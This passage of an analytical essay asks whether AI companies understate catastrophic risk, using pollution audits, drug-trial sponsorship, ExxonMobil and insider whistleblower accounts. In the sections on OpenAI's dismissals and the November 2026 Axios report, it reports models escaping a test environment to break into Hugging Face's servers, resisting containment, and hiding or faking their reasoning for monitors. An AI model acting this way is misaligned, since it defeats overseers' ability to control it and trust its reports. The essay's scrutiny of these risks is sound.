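| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for soot and dust were just under the legal limit, meaning between 75 and 100 percent of it, and only 7 percent were over the limit. The engineers found 59 percent over it. Factories cleaning up just enough to stay legal doesn't explain the auditors' cluster, because the engineers' readings would then have clustered there too, and they didn't.

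Some of this misreporting was probably done to save money rather than to please the plants. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who wrote down a figure just below the limit without measuring would overstate pollution at the cleanest plants as well as understate it at the dirty ones.

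The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution when the factory wasn't paying it, so the selection of more honest auditors can't explain the result. Motivated reasoning doesn't explain it well either, since inventing a measurement is closer to fraud than to wishful thinking. The factories responded by polluting less, particularly the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

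Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from independent pay and how much from the rechecks or the higher fee. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just when the bonus began. The volunteers valuing a company also had an accuracy bonus, and it did not eliminate their bias. But the auditors could earn theirs by taking the measurement and writing down the result, while the volunteers had to correct a judgement they already believed.

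Auditors, factories and the Gujarat regulator's own officials all told the researchers before the experiment that the audits were unreliable, and the officials gave the audit reports little more than a formal review. Economic theory predicts something close to this when listeners know the speaker's motive. But although the regulator knew the reports were worthless in general, it still didn't know which factories were over the limit, so the pollution continued.

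AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous abilities and generally choose their own outside evaluators. The thresholds are a little like pollution limits, so a critic might look for test results that cluster just below them. But each company releases only a few major models a year, and the tests differ from model to model, so there are far too few comparable results to show such a pattern.

### Drug companies and the studies they pay for

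Medicine provides thousands of data points. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compare manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, although only six papers had examined this. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. A trial can pass those checks and still favour the sponsor's new drug, for example by testing it against a weak competitor.

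These are comparisons between existing studies, so they can't prove that the money caused the difference. Companies may, for example, sponsor large trials mainly for drugs that already look promising. The size of the bias is also uncertain. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that nineteen of the papers measured how much better the products appeared in sponsored studies, but their results varied too much to combine.

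The review found no apparent difference in how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. It clearly supports the idea that sponsors overstate benefits, but gives much less support to the idea that they hide dangers, which is the one that bears on developers' statements about catastrophic risk. But drug trials must follow rules about recording side effects, while AI developers have had far more freedom to decide what to record. The mismatch between results and conclusions may be the more useful warning, because a system card could report every test accurately and still open with a summary more reassuring than the results justify.

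### What ExxonMobil's scientists expected

Critics of AI companies often compare them to oil companies. The strongest evidence for the oil side of that comparison is *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published in the journal Science in 2023. They compared forecasts that the company's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, which is roughly what happened.

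In public, ExxonMobil stressed the uncertainty of climate projections. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed them as based on unproven models or speculation. The company rejects the accusation that it hid what it knew, and its scientists did publish a good deal of their work in journals that anyone could read. But its public statements made the danger seem much smaller than its own research did, which counts as understatement under the definition used here.

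The charge against ExxonMobil doesn't depend on the accuracy of its forecasts, although that accuracy made the study famous. If the planet had failed to warm, Raymond's remarks would still have contradicted the best evidence the company had in 1999. Comparing public statements with internal estimates could therefore work for AI too, even though nobody knows the true risk. It would require access to a developer's estimates, and ExxonMobil's took decades to become public.

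Policymakers already draw on such history. After vetoing a bill on the safety of the largest AI models in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the science of testing AI is too immature for policymakers to rely on experiments alone, so it counts historical cases as evidence. It draws a lesson about public transparency and clear standards from consumer products, and one about competing interests and accountability from energy policy. It also includes some examples that turned out well.

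Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use what companies know but verify their safety claims independently, an approach they call "trust but verify". They recommend protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and take no position on any particular bill. History supports independent verification well, because companies in a similar position have sometimes misled the public. That record is enough to justify checking a company's claims, but it would take much more evidence to conclude that AI developers are misleading the public now.

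### How much of this applies to AI

In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk. Tobacco and oil companies did nothing comparable. In 1954, American cigarette makers said in newspaper advertisements that they believed their products were not injurious to health. A company that intended to follow their example would be unlikely to begin by warning publicly that its product might kill everyone.

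This is a serious objection to any claim that AI developers simply deny the danger, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that they understate the risks of their own models. The Gujarat auditors could have agreed that industrial pollution kills people and still reported a false figure for the factory they were auditing. Similarly, a chief executive can be frank about AI in general but not about the company's next model. A general warning is less damaging to the company than a specific one because it applies equally to every competitor and doesn't delay a release.

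People also draw the precedents from famous scandals. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the understatement eventually came out, while an industry that reported its dangers fairly leaves no scandal to write about. Famous scandals therefore can't show how often industries with a motive to play down a danger do so. Suppose 100 industries had such a motive. History books would describe more cases if 90 of them had played down the danger than if ten had, but a reader who knew only the books could not tell which had happened.

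This objection applies less to the Cochrane review, whose reviewers gathered the research on sponsorship systematically, and to the Gujarat experiment, which covered every eligible factory in two regions. But Gujarat was not a typical case, because everyone involved already believed that the audits were bad. Even a perfectly accurate average across industries would be only a starting point for judging any one AI company.

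Nobody can also remeasure catastrophic risk a fortnight later, as an engineer can with soot, which probably makes motivated reasoning easier. The accounting cases in the auditors' experiment had no clear answer, and neither does the question of whether a worrying test result would carry over to real use. The lack of a direct measurement also limits how far the Gujarat remedy could work. An outside evaluator can rerun a test and report whether the model switched off its monitoring software, and a company could be penalised for misreporting that. But nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction this way, so nobody can pay evaluators a bonus for getting it right.

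In the experiments, people leaned towards the side they were given. This could lead to overstatement as well as understatement, because not everyone in an AI company is on the side of release. A safety researcher whose job is to find dangers may see them too readily, while a product manager may be too quick to explain them away. An evaluator or a campaigner whose funding depends on public concern could also see dangers too readily. If a company's staff are biased in different directions, its published account of its risks will depend partly on who has the final say over the text.

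## Accounts from people inside the companies

Staff at a frontier developer often see drafts as well as published versions, so they are well placed to know who has the final say over what the company tells outsiders. Since 2024 a number of them have spoken publicly, many after leaving. They accuse companies of recklessness, meaning taking too much risk, and of understatement, meaning telling the public less than they know. Press reports often conflate the two. A developer that published every worrying test result and then released the model anyway would be reckless but would not have understated the risk.

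### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to press departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. They could not disclose that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces these terms back to about 2017 in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise covered criticism based on facts that were already public, so it went well beyond protecting trade secrets.

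Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasts. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity at stake, which news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

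The news site Vox published the terms that May. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former staff from it. Altman also said he had not known the agreements threatened people's equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provision and approved it. Anthropic's standard severance agreements also had non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, an Anthropic co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones.

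Such agreements are common in the technology industry, so OpenAI's use of them doesn't prove that it had anything alarming to hide. But they make the silence of former staff hard to interpret. By one estimate that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed. If hardly any of them criticised OpenAI before May 2024, they may have been content or just honouring the agreement. The same ambiguity arises in Dye's model, where a manager who discloses nothing may have nothing to report.

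The difficulty is greater at some companies than at others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on whether they say clearly that such agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In January 2026 it gave Anthropic 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter claimed

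In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI.

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their safeguards are, and how great the risks of different harms are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not think all the companies could be relied on to share it voluntarily.

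The signers did not claim that the unpublished information was more alarming than what had been published, and they gave no example of it. They also did not accuse the companies of denying the danger, and they quoted OpenAI's own statement that it would operate as if the risks were existential. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering so few details. The signers' explanation was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving any. Both points are fair, so an outsider can't tell whether a given signer knew something damaging or only feared that the company might one day hide something.

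They asked companies to stop banning risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism by staff. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and that it welcomed rigorous debate. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee. Google did not respond to press enquiries.

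The signers' complaint about the law is well founded. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can be tricked into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release it, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. This would clearly understate the risk, yet Bullock and Arnold conclude that, as of mid-2025, it was highly uncertain whether the company would have broken any law. They also doubt that an employee who gave the results to a government agency in confidence could have challenged being fired for it.

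A California law signed in September 2025 protects some staff at AI companies who report a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. A bill before Congress would go further by covering "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not they are catastrophic. It would protect reports to officials or within the company, but not to journalists. If it passed, the government would probably learn more, but the public would still rely on someone to pass the information on.

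### Complaints about what OpenAI would publish

Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, so he had direct knowledge of its budget. He resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI responded with assurances about its commitment to safety. Leike joined Anthropic.

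Most of this is an accusation of recklessness, but part of it bears on understatement. OpenAI had publicly committed computing power to the team, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, understood Leike to mean that the team still did not get enough. If so, outsiders who had read about the commitment believed that OpenAI was doing more to control the risk than it was.

Kokotajlo made a more direct accusation that August, telling Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

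Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for such systems, left in October 2024 with a similar complaint. According to Fortune, he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He left on friendly terms and had shown Altman a draft of his departure post. Brundage expected to be more persuasive from outside, because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype. If he is right, the public may disregard a company's warnings even when they are sincere.

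A later dispute at OpenAI concerned research on AI's economic effects. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered the departing researcher's accusation in an internal message. Kwon did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he wrote that because it also puts AI into the world, it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes." OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

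According to all these accounts, people other than the researchers had a growing say over what OpenAI published. The accounts don't establish that the changes made the risk look smaller. A reviewer might cut a passage because it reveals a training method to competitors, or because it is wrong. An outsider would need to compare the drafts with the published papers to know why a passage was cut.

### The departures of February 2026

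In one week of February 2026, at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." Axios's *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that he left partly to write poetry.

The cases at OpenAI were quite different from Sharma's. A researcher quit over the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hieu Pham, an OpenAI engineer, wrote in a post alluding to widespread job losses that he finally felt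 "the existential threat that AI is posing".

These events are very weak evidence of understatement, though press reports presented them as a single wave of alarm. Advertising and erotica are not catastrophic risks, and Tech Brew, Axios and KFGO did not report that any of these people accused an employer of withholding evidence about a catastrophic risk. Axios also reported that most people at the companies still expected to manage the technology without serious damage to society.

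### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a much larger audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he could compare how people at the two companies thought about the risk.

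Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, though for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff understood those stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. If Coxon is right about OpenAI, its staff may sincerely describe the risk as smaller than it is. The behavior he describes at Anthropic is closer to recklessness. His separate allegation of concealment, mentioned earlier, was that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the media and express fear in private.

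Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

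These replies confirm that some senior people at Anthropic are very worried. But they post their views online under their own names, so it is hard to call those views hidden. Marks's remark is also evidence against the version of the motive argument in which companies promote their optimists, since Anthropic has not been doing that if he is right. The replies don't show whether Anthropic's official documents convey as much worry as its senior researchers do.

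Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that today's AI is safe to use and that the danger lies in what comes next. He denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, but Anthropic had recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that the speaker of New York's city council had invited Coxon to testify in October alongside representatives of the companies.

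### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the incident independently.

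In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) describe work that gave them an unusually good view of the company's problems. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Korbak had also helped to find out why OpenAI's most advanced models had become harder to monitor by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Wang jointly led a programme that set out evidence-based arguments for the safety of OpenAI's systems.

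OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

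Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruitment, and the IT department failed to remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their letter adds that Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's latest model to the news site The Information.

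The two accounts are partly compatible. An outside evaluator can't investigate a security breach without receiving sensitive information, so "mishandling sensitive information" and "talking to METR" could describe the same messages. Wang doesn't dispute that she had access to the email account, but she denies that the access was improper. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them.

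The three do not allege in these accounts that OpenAI hid evidence of catastrophic risk. They wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. This is favourable testimony from people with good reason to be angry. It seems at odds with what Kokotajlo said about OpenAI in 2024, although a company can welcome argument among its staff and still restrict what they publish. The three thought that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

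That fear is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will probably tell outside evaluators less, in case they are dismissed too. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had reported similar treatment earlier, in 2024. He said that OpenAI had fired him for raising security concerns with its board, and that a company lawyer had asked him beforehand whether he was loyal. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his account.

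### Which accounts describe understatement

Most of these people thought that their employer was taking too much risk. Fewer said that it was keeping something from the public.

| Account | Did they say the public was told too little? |
|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" signers, 2024 | In part: they said companies held unpublished information and might not share it |
| Leike, 2024 | Indirectly: his team went short of resources despite a public commitment |
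| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Yes: communications and lobbying staff influenced research on risk |
| Brundage, 2024 | Yes: OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could publish |
| February 2026 departures | No |
| Coxon, 2026 | Yes: executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in public than in private |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Not about the past: they feared that staff would now speak less freely |

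The direct support therefore comes from three people. Kokotajlo and Brundage described restrictions on OpenAI's research in 2024, and Coxon described a difference between public and private talk. None of the three has identified a specific danger that a company knew about and did not disclose. Their accounts are much weaker than the evidence against ExxonMobil, because researchers in that case could compare the company's internal forecasts with its public statements.

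### "Pacing the Frontier"

Individual witnesses may not be typical, so it helps to know what larger groups of employees think. The largest group to speak publicly did so on July 28, 2026, in the petition "Pacing the Frontier", quoted earlier for its phrase "intense competitive pressure".

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to slow the automation of AI research if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that AI capabilities might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems.

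akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later rose to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

The signers included some very senior people. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed too, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief AI scientist. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists neither Altman nor Hassabis among the key signers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies.

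This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies forbid their staff to discuss losing control of AI. Some signers attached comments in far stronger language. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a point at which AI improves itself faster and faster.

The joint text was milder, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called it an understatement in a clause-by-clause critique. He objected to the opening, in which the signers say that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. He also thought that readers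 would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while many signers meant the end of humanity.

Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately, and rightly, as ambiguous as possible, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. If so, many of the signers published a weaker statement than they believed, to build a coalition, and profit had little to do with it. The same thing can happen inside a company when people with different views have to agree on a document.

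The petition also can't show what most employees think. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with it or never seen it. People could also sign without being very alarmed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause.

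### The Axios report of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) appeared on November 24, shortly after Anthropic's share offering. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely.

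The sources said that in internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

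OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The spokesperson added that the company had been clear that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs ..." and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed the description of the models.

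Mills's sources mostly describe danger and disagreement, and Mills notes that leaders of both companies have spoken publicly about these risks. The complaint that executives have lost touch with the risk is the most relevant to understatement. Such executives may sincerely give the public a milder account than their own researchers would, either because bad news gets weaker as it passes up through managers or because they would rather not believe it.

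That complaint is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that the most senior people are the most worried. But Marks was writing about Anthropic and may have been thinking of senior researchers, whereas Mills doesn't say which company's executives the employees meant. "Many" employees could also mean 50 or 2,000, and the report doesn't specify how many of the two dozen sources worked at each company or had seen the tests themselves. The claims about hidden reasoning should be easier to check, because outside evaluators with enough access could test the same models.

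### What a survey would need to ask

A good survey could avoid the problem of who chooses to speak. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically whether people losing control of advanced AI would cause such an outcome, the typical answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower figure. These estimates are too sensitive to wording to support fine comparisons.

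The figures also don't separate company employees from academics, so they can't show whether working for a developer makes people more optimistic. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent can't show this either, because it comes from one man whose job is to think about what could go wrong.

A more useful survey would ask the same questions anonymously of safety researchers, product staff and executives at each developer, and of academics with similar expertise. If employees and academics gave different answers, that wouldn't prove that employment had changed anyone's mind, since optimists may be more willing to join. But if employees anonymously estimated a much higher risk than their company described in public, that would be good evidence of understatement.

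### How far to trust the witnesses

People who resign in protest are more worried than the colleagues they leave behind, which can heavily skew what the public hears. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are very worried. Half of the worried people leave, along with one in twenty of the others. The very worried then make up 53 percent of those who left and less than 6 percent of those who stayed, compared with 10 percent of the original staff. A journalist who interviewed only former employees would greatly overestimate how common serious worry was at the company, and one who relied on current employees would underestimate it.

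Some of the witnesses also have interests at stake. Leike went to Anthropic, a direct competitor of the company he criticised. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter as former OpenAI employees, now work there too. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that would presumably attract less attention if people stopped worrying about AI. AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, and Kokotajlo supports one of its campaigns, so its account of his case is not neutral. These interests don't make the claims false, and someone who thinks OpenAI is careless has an honest reason to move to a company that seems more careful.

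Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the clearest example here of a costly signal, a statement or act that is informative because faking it would be expensive. OpenAI later said he could keep his equity, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is good evidence that he cared a great deal about being free to speak, but weaker evidence for his claims about what OpenAI would publish. He made most of those claims months later, when they no longer put his equity at risk.

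Hubinger and Marks had less to gain from speaking than most. They spoke while their employer was preparing to go public, and they still had to work with the people they were describing. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there. His case suggests that a critic can keep a senior job, at least if the criticism is general.

The anonymous sources may have the most detailed knowledge, but they are the hardest to assess. An employee can safely sign a petition that describes no test results, but risks being identified and fired for describing a specific result to a reporter. Insiders therefore tend to sign general statements and give the details anonymously. A named witness describing a specific finding would be much better evidence than either.

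## How companies' public statements have changed

Outsiders can compare what a chief executive wrote in 2015 with what the same person wrote in 2025, though they can't check what Coxon's colleagues told one another in private. Critics who make this comparison often conclude that AI executives said less about catastrophe as their companies grew richer. Altman's statements up to the summer of 2025 fit that conclusion fairly well, and Amodei's mostly don't. Each man's statements from 2026 are mixed.

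### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2025

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI launched in December 2015. In February of that year, he wrote in a personal essay that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was still blunt in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, when he spoke of "lights out for all of us".

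In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for federal licensing and external audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of what AI companies and their leaders say about extreme risks. He was less forthcoming about the danger itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from the 2015 essay, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was the industry causing significant harm to the world, and did not mention extinction.

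Two weeks after his Senate testimony, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The testimony and the statement are consistent, but a senator who had heard only the testimony would have thought Altman's fears were milder.

His tone then became more hopeful. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he did not mention extinction and specified only one downside, upheaval in the labour market. In May 2025 he told the Senat that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A month later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

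Altman's 2025 testimony shows that what he wanted governments to do had changed. It is weaker evidence that he was presenting the risk as smaller, because someone can think a danger is enormous and still expect a licensing office to handle it badly. "The Gentle Singularity" is better evidence, since in it he described how he expected events to go. But the words "impressive but manageable" don't fully represent the essay, because he also wrote that the world needed to solve the alignment problem and put this first in his suggested path forward.

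The Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI's Sam Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings", which fairly describes his tone. The company's own website did not always match that tone. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down to study them.

### Dario Amodei's number and his essays

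In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". The later phrase is looser and could cover outcomes short of catastrophe, so the figures don't show that his estimate rose. They also give no sign that it fell as Anthropic's value grew from a few billion dollars to $183 billion.

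Dario Amodei's essays have alternated between hope and alarm. He wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), a 14,000-word account of how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. His 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) was about the dangers. In it he criticised "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, but also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his "somewhat awkward" admission that AI companies are themselves a source of risk.

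In June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly made, and thought that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more closely. He was also unusually direct about why Anthropic had asked for less until then. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company already thought that AI might one day threaten humanity, but it supported only milder measures, such as transparency laws, partly because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and partly because those measures "felt like all that was possible."

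If that is accurate, Anthropic's lobbying in those years understated its level of worry, and the reason was political realism rather than profit. But Amodei is explaining his own company's past and has an interest in giving the more flattering reason.

By November 2026, the month of Anthropic's share sale, Amodei was rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers and governments behave. This is compatible with the 25 percent estimate, just as insurers can estimate a driver's chance of crashing even though it depends on how they drive. But the argument draws attention to the difference a careful developer can make, which is convenient for a company that presents itself as careful.

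### Softer on jobs, sharper on losing control

In May 2026, Fortune reported that both men had softened their warnings about jobs. A year earlier, Amodei had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The change looked convenient because both companies were preparing to sell shares, but there was also some evidence to support it. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people in 2026, and some of the companies named AI as a factor. In June, Amodei still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss.

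In this episode, both men changed the emphasis of their warnings about lost jobs within about a year, when this suited their companies. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the evidence or the share sale had prompted the change. Lost jobs are not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, so the episode can't show that either man understated the chance of a disaster.

In the months after the companies softened their warnings about mass unemployment, their warnings about losing control of AI became sharper. The comparison is rough, but if the prospect of a share sale made executives play down everything alarming, both sets of warnings should have softened. One possible explanation is that talk of mass unemployment hurts the companies' sales more, because their customers' employees will hear it.

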